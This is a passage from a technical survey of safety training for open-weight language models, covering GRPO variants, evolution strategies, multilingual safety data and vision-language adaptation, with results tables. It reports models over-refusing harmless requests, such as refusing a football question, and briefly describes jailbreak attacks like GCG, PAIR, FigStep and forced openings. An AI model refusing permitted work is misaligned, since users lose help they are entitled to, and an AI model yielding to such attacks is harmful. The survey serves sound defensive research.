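3. The model trains with GRPO. A response with the wrong format earns nothing. Otherwise, a general reward model scores answers to harmless prompts, and OpenAI's Moderation API scores answers to harmful ones.

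If $s$ is the highest harm score that the API gives an answer in any category, the reward on a harmful prompt is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s < 0.1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This reward depends only on the answer, so a response with dangerous reasoning and a clean refusal receives the full reward. TARS therefore does not directly address the cases that Yun and colleagues counted.

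The harmless prompts were essential. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising and the model's reasoning got shorter. Asked how to shoot a goal in football, the model reasoned about players getting injured and refused to answer. Keeping SFT light also mattered, because doubling the passes through the data and raising the learning rate made the model's answers less varied, which left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to choose between.

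Kim and colleagues compared four methods on the same prompts with matched compute: further SFT on eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt, DPO on ranked responses, reinforcement learning without reasoning, and TARS. The model trained without reasoning had also learned from answers alone in its initial SFT, while the other three started from the same SFT checkpoint. Kim and colleagues repeated each method with harmful prompts making up 10 to 90 per cent of the data, then attacked the models with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP (a method that rewrites requests persuasively) and measured over-refusal with XSTest.

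TARS had the best trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Reinforcement learning without reasoning outperformed SFT with reasoning. Training on more harmful prompts made the reinforcement learning models safer but barely affected the SFT and DPO models. These results are better evidence for reinforcement learning than the comparison by Jia and colleagues, because they include attacks and over-refusal.

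TARS's advantage over SFT depends on the attack. Under PAIR, among responses with finished reasoning, TARS gave a safe answer in 94.5 per cent and the SFT model in 73.0 per cent. Under GCG, the published rates work out to an overall ASR of about 10 per cent for TARS and 18 per cent for SFT. GCG also reversed one of the rankings, since SFT with reasoning resisted it better than reinforcement learning without reasoning. The attack forces a harmful opening where the reasoning should be, but a model trained to reason often still writes a separate, safe answer afterwards.

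Each run took 5 to 10 hours on four A6000 GPUs, or 20 to 40 GPU-hours. That is affordable, but the model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger models that already reason well.

### When every sampled answer is unsafe

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled answers earn the same reward, a weakness that matters most for the least safe models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out how often this happens. If each answer to a prompt is safe with probability $p$ and the model writes $G$ independent answers, the chance that the group contains both safe and unsafe ones is

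$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the answers are safe and that all are unsafe. With the common choice of $G = 8$, the chance of a mixed group is about 99 per cent at $p = 0.5$, 34 per cent at $p = 0.05$ and 8 per cent at $p = 0.01$. The model therefore learns least often from the prompts it handles worst. Larger groups help slowly. At $p = 0.01$, a 99 per cent chance of a mixed group would require about 460 answers per prompt, and each answer from a reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens.

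The formula also gives a low chance when $p$ is near 1, but the model is then already safe and has little left to learn. GRPO handles both situations the same way. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with GRPO on harmful prompts, about half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe responses.

They also found that the unsafe answers became more varied during training. Some versions of GRPO add a bonus for entropy, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. When the advantages vanish, only this bonus and the KL penalty remain. For a prompt on which all the answers within reach are unsafe, the best policy is then

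$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues set both to 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the reference model gives two harmful answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their square roots are 0.95 and 0.32, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. The model now gives the second harmful answer more often and is no safer. Without the entropy bonus, $\alpha$ is 1 and the probabilities stay where they were, so a team can avoid this problem by leaving the bonus out. The missing signal remains.

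### Beacon: adding a safe answer to GRPO

Beacon, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, gives the model a safe answer to copy. For a harmful prompt $x$ with a safe response $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, training raises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

The second term is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, averaged over the tokens. It works even when all eight sampled answers are unsafe. If it raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.05, the chance of a mixed group rises from 8 to 34 per cent, so GRPO more often has both safe and unsafe answers to compare.

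Beacon makes three other changes. It ranks the eight answers by advantage, pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, then drops the pair with the smallest difference. On harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, helpfulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless answer gets a low reward. An extra KL penalty, applied only to harmless prompts, keeps the model's behaviour on them close to the original.

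The safe responses come from ThinkSafe, an SFT method published by Lee and colleagues in 2026 in which a reasoning model generates its own safety examples. Chen and colleagues compared Beacon with ThinkSafe, plain GRPO and SFT on older datasets. The table gives each method's average safety error, the mean of the harmful response rates on three benchmarks and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | R1-Distill-7B (%) | R1-Distill-8B (%) |
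|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.58 | 19.57 | 43.73 | 39.10 |
| SafeChain | 31.64 | 29.44 | 37.97 | 33.72 |
| STAR-1 | 20.36 | 15.44 | 38.02 | 13.59 |
| GRPO | 24.94 | 15.52 | 24.69 | 16.12 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.05 | 4.50 | 29.46 | 19.09 |
| Beacon | 1.69 | 1.88 | 16.26 | 6.27 |

Beacon has the lowest error on every model, but the ranking of the other methods varies by model. ThinkSafe is far better than GRPO on both Qwen3 models. On the 7B distillation, GRPO is better than ThinkSafe, and on the 8B distillation, STAR-1 beats both. Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning is better overall. ThinkSafe may do better on Qwen3 because those models start out safer and can therefore write better safety examples for themselves.

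The average can also be misleading. A model that refused every prompt would score 25, much better than the untrained 7B distillation. GRPO's poor result on Qwen3-4B comes from StrongREJECT alone, where its harmful rate rose from 8.3 to 32.0 per cent while the rates on the other two benchmarks fell. If the StrongREJECT rate had stayed the same, GRPO's average would have been about 19, slightly better than STAR-1's. GRPO improved the StrongREJECT score of all three other models, so the rise may have been one bad run. On HarmBench, Beacon hardly improved on GRPO for the 7B distillation (30.9 per cent harmful against 31.9) and did slightly worse for the 8B one (20.9 against 18.8).

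The comparison is Beacon's own, and the older methods may not have been at their best. STAR-1 reduced the 7B distillation's error by less than 6 points here, but its developers reported a safety gain of nearly 48 points on the same model, and Jia and colleagues also found a large gain. The tests and judges differ, and the training may differ too. Chen and colleagues report fine-tuning all models using LoRA on only two of the matrices in each attention layer, which may be too light a change for STAR-1. The Qwen3-8B results are similarly puzzling, since SFT followed by GRPO had an error of 12.49 per cent, while ThinkSafe's SFT alone reached 4.50 per cent.

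It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the safe answers. On Qwen3-8B, removing them from the full method raised the error only from 1.88 to 4.68, still far below plain GRPO's 15.52. Adding only the filtering step to GRPO lowered the error to 5.16. That step drops answers with little contrast and can't create a signal in a group where all the answers are equally unsafe, so vanishing signals may explain less of GRPO's weakness than the theory suggests. The average error of 2.36 reported for a version with 14.4 per cent over-refusal also can't be right as labelled, because that over-refusal alone would add 3.6 to an average of four tests.

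Chen and colleagues also report average ASRs of 1.33 per cent for Beacon, 6.58 per cent for ThinkSafe and 11.75 per cent for GRPO under GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and TAP (a search over many rewordings). These figures are hard to interpret because GRPO's rate under attack is lower than its rate in the main HarmBench test, which was at least 18.8 per cent on all four models in the table. The two tests probably used different prompts or judges.

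The safety tax again depended on the model and on the source of the training examples. Beacon slightly raised all four models' average scores on four reasoning tests. On the 8B distillation, GRPO lowered the average from 67.7 to 63.3 and STAR-1 lowered it to 64.5, while ThinkSafe left it at 67.6. Self-generated examples require less change in the model's style than another model's examples do, which may be why ThinkSafe barely lowered the average.

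Beacon takes much more compute than SFT on 1,000 examples. Each Beacon run sampled 72 responses at each of 4,500 steps, for a total of 324,000 responses of up to 8,192 tokens, on four A100 GPUs. On the Qwen3 models, ThinkSafe achieves more than four fifths of Beacon's improvement without reinforcement learning, so a small team could reasonably start with ThinkSafe. On the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Beacon's extra compute yields a much larger additional improvement.

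### ESPG: 30 prompts and no gradients

Latif and colleagues tried to avoid both the missing signal and the memory that training needs. Their method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random changes to its weights:

1. The program makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Each copy answers 10 prompts from a set of 30, half of them harmful.
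3. Claude Opus 4.8 grades the answers. On harmful prompts, the final answer counts for three quarters of the reward and the reasoning for one quarter. On harmless prompts, the reward measures helpfulness.
4. The program combines the noise from all the copies, giving positive weight to those with above-average rewards and negative weight to the rest, and moves the model in that direction.

The update is

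$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\hat g_t - \eta\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the combined direction, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the last term pulls the weights back to their starting values. With the settings in the experiment ($\eta = 0.0005$, $\lambda = 10$), each step removes 0.5 per cent of the distance the model has moved. The method never computes a gradient, so it needs little more memory than running the model does.

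During training, a system prompt instructs the model to assess each request and refuse harmful ones. The model then gives some safe answers even to prompts on which it would otherwise always fail, so answers to the same prompt receive different rewards. Latif and colleagues removed the system prompt for testing, much as Meta did in context distillation.

Applying ESPG to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-3B, reduced the share of complete responses judged unsafe from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent on 200 harmful prompts with eight responses each. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction was 3.5 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 93.0 to 92.5 per cent. With only the pull towards the starting weights removed, the unsafe rate was 13.8 per cent.

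The comparison with GRPO is much weaker. GRPO left the unsafe rate at 15.2 per cent and lowered mathematics accuracy to 88.0. However, it trained on 1,000 prompts, 80 per cent of them harmful, and generated 19,200 responses, compared with 90,000 for ESPG. Latif and colleagues report that GRPO runs on 30 to 800 prompts did no better, but the difference in results could still come from the data or the number of responses rather than the algorithm.

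Several other controls are missing. Each method had only one training run. The same judge model graded both the training and the test, and ESPG received about 3,000 grades for each training prompt, so it had many chances to learn that judge's preferences. Latif and colleagues had checked earlier versions on the same 200 test prompts. They did not measure over-refusal on a separate set of harmless prompts, so the model may simply be refusing more often.

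ESPG also takes more resources to run than its 30 prompts suggest. Latif and colleagues estimate that it needed slightly less computation than GRPO, but a proprietary model had to grade tens of thousands of responses, and harmful prompts usually required two calls each. STAR-1's 1,000 examples are already available and need no judge during training. Latif and colleagues list a comparison with SFT on matched data as future work, and a small team would need that result before choosing ESPG.

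## Apertus and MSafeTemp: safety training in 44 languages

Nearly all the results so far come from English prompts, although people use open-weight models in dozens of languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models in up to 60 languages and built MSafeTemp, a dataset for safety training in 44 languages. They work at ETH Zurich and helped develop Apertus 1.5, the newer version of the fully open Swiss model, so some of the models they tested are their own.

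### What an English test misses

Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and made many variants of each in other languages. Some are translations with generic details, while others name local groups, institutions or events. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open-weight judge model from OpenAI, labelled the answers. The last column shows refusals of harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones.

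| Model | English originals, ASR (%) | Translated, ASR (%) | Localised, ASR (%) | Harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B Instruct | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B Instruct | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
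| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |

Olmo complied with none of the original English requests, so it would rank among the safest models on an English test, but it complied with 13.7 per cent of the translated variants. Llama failed more often in English. The translated variants also differ from the originals in wording, so English variants made by the same process give a fairer comparison. On those, Olmo's ASR was 0.2 per cent and Llama's was 8.0 per cent, so both gaps remain.

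The averages don't show how much ASR varied between languages. Olmo's ASR was 2.4 per cent in French and 25.8 in Albanian. A shortage of training text can't be the only reason for such differences, because Llama's ASR was 14.5 per cent in Japanese and 1.4 in Tagalog. Apertus 1.5's ASR was 15.5 per cent in Yoruba and 11.1 in Hausa, although the model looks very safe on average.

Qwen3.5 27B is the only model in the table that both has an ASR below 1 per cent and refuses few harmless prompts. However, it refused 17.0 per cent of the harmless prompts in a second test set, and 31.1 per cent of the harmless HarmBench variants when they were inside a jailbreak.

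### Building prompts from templates

Safety data in other languages is hard to produce because native speakers who can write attacks are expensive to hire, and well-aligned models tend to refuse to translate harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues work around this by separating the words that make a request harmful from the rest of the sentence.

Suppose the original request is "Explain how to get untaxed cigarettes past a customs officer." The pipeline would treat it as follows:

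1. Gemma 4 31B replaces the harmful details with labelled slots, which gives "Explain how to get ⟨goods⟩ past ⟨person⟩." GPT-OSS-120B checks that the template still makes sense.
2. Gemma translates the sentence and leaves the slots alone. The judge model checks the translation, and Gemma writes two paraphrases.
3. Gemma fills the slots in the target language. A harmful version might have counterfeit watches and a border guard, and a harmless one a birthday cake and a curious flatmate. A local version for Swiss German might have cheap German meat and the customs post in Basel.
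4. GPT-OSS-120B discards versions that are incoherent, badly written or wrongly labelled as harmful or harmless.

The local details come from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists groups, organisations, events and sensitive concepts. Gemma wrote the cards, and Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, the only proprietary model in the pipeline, checked them.

Neuwinger and colleagues built the training data from 2,500 harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, nearly all already written as jailbreaks. Each prompt has three templates per language, and each template is filled in with five sets of details, which gives up to 15 harmful versions of the prompt in every language. This produced about 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages, including some 207,000 harmless ones and 97,000 localised ones. They set aside 500 of the original prompts, and every version made from them, for testing. The HarmBench variants,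 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, are also only for testing.

The corpus is less varied than its size suggests, because every prompt derives from one of 2,500 requests. Each version keeps the harm category of its original, even if a local detail makes the request more serious.

Localised prompts were mostly not stronger attacks than generic ones. In a paired comparison on HarmBench, they lowered the ASR of five of the seven models. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the details, local and generic versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in at least one version succeeded in both. In one German example, Olmo 3 7B refused five generic requests to organise harassment but complied when the request named a real extremist movement. Local details therefore improve coverage even though they don't raise the average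 ASR.

Safety professionals who spoke the languages made 600 judgements on a sample of prompts in 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 per cent of the "benign" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful to them. The measured over-refusal rate is therefore probably too high, because it counts some reasonable refusals. The same labelling mistakes matter more in training, where they could teach a model to answer requests it should refuse. Ten of the 11 languages were European and the other was Chinese, so nobody checked the prompts in African languages such as Yoruba or Hausa, where Apertus 1.5 did worst.

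### SFT, then DPO on the model's own answers

Neuwinger and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of safety data and general instructions from Dolci, Olmo 3's public post-training data. For Apertus, about 10 per cent of the training signal came from refusals of harmful prompts and 16 per cent from helpful answers to harmless ones. They added a set of short harmless requests because the safety data would otherwise have almost always paired short requests with refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* used far less data and found a similar problem.

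The Apertus run used 128 GH200 GPUs for a single pass, but the total computation was modest. Its 3,543 steps covered at most 1.86 billion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 60 GPU-hours, or roughly \$120 at \$2 per GPU-hour. This assumes the usual six operations per parameter per token and GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second. A small team could reuse the published data, though full fine-tuning still needs several GPUs to hold the model.

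The second stage applies DPO to on-policy data. The fine-tuned model writes three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, plus one refusal forced by a system instruction. GPT-OSS-120B labels them. A harmful prompt yields a pair only if the model both refused and complied, and the refusal is the preferred answer. For a harmless prompt, a helpful answer is preferred and a refusal is rejected. If the model never refused by itself, the forced refusal serves as the rejected answer.

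For Apertus this gave 58,272 pairs, of which 53,184 (91 per cent) came from harmless prompts. Most harmful prompts gave no pair because the model no longer complied with them. The stage therefore mainly teaches the model when not to refuse, which is the opposite of Egida. The sampling is wasteful. If the model answered every safety prompt in the SFT mixture, it wrote about a million answers to produce these pairs, not counting the forced refusals.

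The loss also includes an SFT term on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2, to reduce the risk that DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely.

The table gives the results on HarmBench variants and their harmless counterparts, averaged over languages, together with OR-Bench and GSM8K.

| Model and stage | ASR (%) | Harmless refused (%) | OR-Bench refused (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
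| Apertus 8B Instruct | 10.3 | 10.3 | 82.6 | 63.3 |
| + SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 50.3 |
| + SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 34.6 | 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 | 23.2 | 83.2 | 80.2 |
| + SFT | 3.0 | 13.5 | 45.6 | 72.8 |
| + SFT and DPO | 1.3 | 6.0 | 38.4 | 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 21.5 | 2.7 | 52.5 | 83.0 |
| + SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 75.6 |
| + SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 49.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 84.0 |
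| + SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 35.7 | 67.9 |
| + SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 24.8 | 68.5 |

For Apertus 8B, SFT produced most of the safety improvement, and DPO more than reversed the rise in over-refusal. DPO didn't make any of the four models much less safe, whereas Olmo 3's general DPO stage had increased unsafe answers. The likely reason is that the preference pairs here include some harmful prompts for which refusing is the better answer. Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test how many such prompts the method needs.

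Olmo ended with seven times its original over-refusal rate, and the increase was almost entirely outside English. Its refusal rate for harmless prompts went from 10.3 to 10.1 per cent in English, but from 0.3 to 45.1 per cent in Swahili and from 0.4 to 43.6 per cent in Estonian. Its ASR fell from 20.3 to 1.0 per cent in Swahili and from 16.4 to 2.0 per cent in Estonian, so part of the safety gain in these languages may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Testing the finished model only in English would have missed the rise in over-refusal, just as English testing missed the original safety gap.

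It is also less certain that DPO corrects over-refusal on prompts from other sources. On OR-Bench, refusals rose again after DPO for Apertus 8B and Olmo, and Llama's refusal rate went from 4.6 per cent at the start to 24.8 per cent at the end. Some of these refusals may be correct, because the judge model classified about a fifth of OR-Bench's prompts as harmful. On four other English tests of over-refusal, Apertus 1.5 improved after SFT and again after DPO. DPO therefore probably does correct over-refusal, but most strongly on prompts that resemble the training pairs.

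Apertus 8B lost 12 points on GSM8K and Llama lost over 15, perhaps more because of the general instructions than the safety data. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained the base version of Apertus 1.5 on the whole mixture, its GSM8K score fell from 67.6 to 58.0, but on the safety data alone it fell only to 66.8. The finished models had already gone through their developers' own instruction training, and another round of SFT on a different mixture may have overwritten part of it. A run on the general data alone would show whether that data caused the loss, but their tables don't include one. A team that starts from a released model could try much less SFT, or LoRA, before accepting such a large loss.

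Models from the GPT-OSS family checked the training data, chose the preference pairs and scored the tests, so the trained models could have learned to produce the kind of refusal that family rates highly. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other judge models re-score 5,000 answers from Apertus and Llama. These judges agreed only moderately with the main judge about which answers were harmful, because the main judge was stricter. Their scores still confirmed that training lowered the ASR and that over-refusal fell from SFT to DPO. Most of the over-refusal that appeared after SFT consisted of partial or hedged answers rather than outright refusals, at least for these two models.

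All the prompts are single-turn and follow fixed templates. Training cut Apertus 8B's ASR on jailbroken HarmBench requests from 31.8 to 0.2 per cent, but the jailbreaks came from a fixed collection and the training data also contained jailbreaks. Neuwinger and colleagues didn't search for new attacks against the trained models. They also left out reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their results whether GRPO would balance refusal and helpfulness better than DPO.

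### Languages absent from the training

Sixteen of the 60 test languages don't appear in MSafeTemp's training data. After SFT and DPO, the models were nearly as safe in those 16 languages as in the other 44.

| Model | Trained languages, ASR before and after (%) | Other languages, ASR before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B Instruct | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
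| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

This is a good result, because the HarmBench requests were also new to the models. Basque and Georgian have no close relative in the training set, yet they improved about as much as languages that do, such as Bosnian (close to Croatian and Serbian) and Galician (close to Portuguese and Spanish).

Apertus remained more vulnerable in two African languages. Its ASR fell only from 11.1 to 6.9 per cent in Hausa and from 12.4 to 9.7 per cent in Zulu, while the other 14 languages averaged 1.4 per cent. Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1 per cent, even though Amharic was in the training data. The original model may have written Amharic too poorly to give harmful help, and training may have made its answers more coherent.

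*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, cites work that may help explain why safety carries over between languages. That work found a shared direction for refusal in models' internal states across safety-aligned languages. If refusal works this way, training in a few dozen languages could strengthen it in many more. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) attributes failures to a poor mapping between languages, in which the model reliably separates harmful from harmless requests in English but doesn't connect requests in a low-resource language to that boundary. Apertus's results in Hausa and Zulu would fit this explanation, though Neuwinger and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal states.

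*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodebska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), an independent study, found that safety training in English alone did not transfer reliably to other languages. Krasnodebska and colleagues built RefusEU, a dataset covering 12 European languages, and used it for DPO. A 70-billion-parameter Llama stayed safe across languages with little loss of performance, but smaller models struggled, especially in low-resource languages. For these cases, they suggest combining balanced multilingual data with translation of some of the text. The two studies are compatible, since MSafeTemp's transfer came from training in 43 languages besides English.

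Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, its ASR averaged 0.0 per cent over nine languages other than English, compared with 0.9 for their own version and 3.3 for the original model. Its ASR was just as low in the non-European languages Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The training may have transferred remarkably well to those languages, or the model may refuse too much, but Neuwinger and colleagues report no over-refusal rate for it.

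A team may not need to write answers in each language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), from Tongji University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a method that transfers a model's existing safety behaviour from a language such as English to one such as Javanese, using only prompts in several languages. The paper reports gains in languages absent from the training and no loss of general ability. The method needs a model that is already safe in at least one language. Olmo would qualify on the HarmBench results, but Llama 3.3 70B, which failed most often in English, would be a poor candidate for transfer from English.

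## Vision-language models and agents: whether safety training on text carries over

Safety training in 44 languages carried over well to 16 others, but every prompt was text that called for a text answer. Open-weight models increasingly also accept images and speech and use tools. A model given images or speech has to recognise harm in a different form, but the right response is still a refusal in words. When a model uses tools, it has to withhold harmful actions, sometimes halfway through a task that began harmlessly. Safety training could carry over to images and still fail on tools, so developers need to test the two separately.

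### Adapting a chat model to images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, adapted Llama 2-Chat 7B to images using the recipe for LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model. In the adapted model, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network called the projector converts these into embeddings, and the language model processes them together with the text embeddings.

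Training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, on captioned images. The second trains both the projector and the language model on questions and answers about images, using the ordinary SFT loss. This second stage changes the language model's weights, so it can damage the model's refusals.

Lee and colleagues removed unsafe examples from the training data, using Llama Guard 3 for the text and a detector of explicit content for the images. The attack success rate (ASR) on harmful text prompts still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent, while the average score on seven ordinary language tests stayed at 51.4. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 68.0 to 19.6 per cent, so the model also lost much of its over-refusal. The ASR was 96.2 per cent on harmful prompts with images, including those from FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the picture as written words.

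The drop in refusals on text prompts may have little to do with images, because fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken refusals. A control run on a similar amount of text would show how much the images add to the drop.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible by giving the original and adapted models the same harmful questions and computing the cosine similarity of their internal states at each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest. In 2024, Li, Yao and colleagues had linked layers 6 to 14 of language models to refusal.

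That pattern alone is weak evidence, because the deepest layers changed even more. A second experiment is more convincing. Freezing layers 6 to 14 during adaptation gave an ASR of 41.3 per cent on text prompts, compared with 65.3 per cent for freezing the layers below and 61.6 per cent for freezing those above. With no layers frozen, the ASR was 54.4 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 58.6 per cent in another. Freezing layers 6 to 14 didn't reduce accuracy on image tasks. However, the ASR on image prompts was still 91.5 per cent, so preserving a model's refusals of harmful text evidently does little to make it refuse harmful images.

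### Safety data with images

The obvious remedy is to train on safety data that contains images. In 2024, Zong and colleagues published VLGuard, a small SFT dataset with 2,000 training images. Lee and colleagues tried mixing it into the second stage of adaptation and, separately, training on it afterwards.

They also tested DPO. Because Llama 2-Chat had already been through RLHF, they switched to Tülu 2 7B, which has the same architecture but had been trained only with SFT. They trained one version on SafeRLHF, a text-only preference dataset, and another on SPA-VL, which contains pairs of answers to questions about images. The last column of the table shows average accuracy on three tests of image understanding.

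| Model and training | Text prompts, ASR (%) | Image prompts, ASR (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Image tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, adapted | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| + VLGuard, mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| + VLGuard, afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Tülu 2, adapted | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| + DPO on text pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| + DPO on SPA-VL | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

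Mixing in VLGuard nearly eliminated failures on image prompts but barely reduced them on text prompts. The 3.1 per cent average includes an attack success rate of 39.5 per cent on SIUO, a smaller test that pairs images with questions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Training on VLGuard afterwards made the model very safe and much less useful. Nearly all of its loss on image tasks came from one test, MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2 to 2.0 per cent. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. The model must have stopped answering in the expected form, perhaps because it refused, so the score doesn't show that it became worse at interpreting images. It lost 5.2 and 2.8 points on the other two tests.

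DPO on text pairs from SafeRLHF lowered the attack success rate by 24 points on text prompts but by less than 5 points on image prompts. Training on SPA-VL, which includes images, lowered both rates much more, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

In the Llama and Tülu results, the effect of the training method can't be separated from that of the starting model, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna 7B as the starting model throughout. SFT was again safer than DPO but refused far more harmless prompts. After SFT on VLGuard, the attack success rate on image prompts was 1.1 per cent and the model refused 92.8 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 21.3 and 57.0 per cent after DPO on SPA-VL.

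SFT also costs less than DPO. On four H100 GPUs, adaptation took about 6 hours (\$48 at \$2 per GPU-hour), safety SFT about 1 hour (\$8) and DPO about 18 hours (\$144).

### How much preference data

In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues built their 100,788 preference pairs automatically. They searched a public image collection for pictures related to 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini wrote an easy question, a hard question and a hard statement for each picture, and 12 models supplied the answers. GPT-4V then chose the better of two answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair twice and reversing their order the second time.

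A separate safety classifier marked 11.7 per cent of the preferred answers and 42.2 per cent of the rejected ones as unsafe. Some pairs may therefore train the model towards a harmful answer, and a team could remove them with SafeDPO's rules.

The table shows how the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B changed with the number of training pairs. MM-SafetyBench uses harmful questions, most of them with images. The other test uses harmful text requests with an added instruction to begin the response with "Absolutely, here's".

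| Training pairs | DPO: MM-SafetyBench, ASR (%) | DPO: forced opening, ASR (%) | PPO: MM-SafetyBench, ASR (%) | PPO: forced opening, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 99.8 | 20.5 | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 96.7 | 18.8 | 98.5 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 40.0 | 10.3 | 85.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 17.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 90,000 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

DPO needed fewer pairs than PPO, and 10,000 were enough for most of the gain. But when the answers in about 10,000 pairs came only from the three safest models, the ASR after DPO was 65.4 per cent on the forced-opening test, ten times the rate with answers from all 12 models. Pairs in which both answers are safe give the model few examples of what to avoid.

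Absolute attack success rates (ASRs) depend heavily on the test procedure. LLaVA 1.5 had an ASR of 20.5 per cent on MM-SafetyBench here, but Lee and colleagues measured 97.3 per cent for the same model on their image tests.

Helpfulness scores improved with more data, but GPT-4 considered both helpfulness and safety when assigning them, so a safer answer could score as more helpful. The XSTest results from Lee and colleagues are more worrying because DPO on SPA-VL roughly tripled Tülu's refusals of harmless prompts.

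### Merging two models

Lee and colleagues prefer to train for safety and image conversation separately and then average the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the Llama model trained on VLGuard after adaptation, and $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ is the same adapted model after further training on 46,000 conversations about images. They argue that safety training and visual training push the weights in different directions, so neither works well when both are done at once, and doing them in sequence makes the model forget the first.

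Since both models start from the same adapted weights $\theta_0$, the formula is equivalent to

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_{\text{safe}}-\theta_0) + (1-\alpha)(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_0).$$

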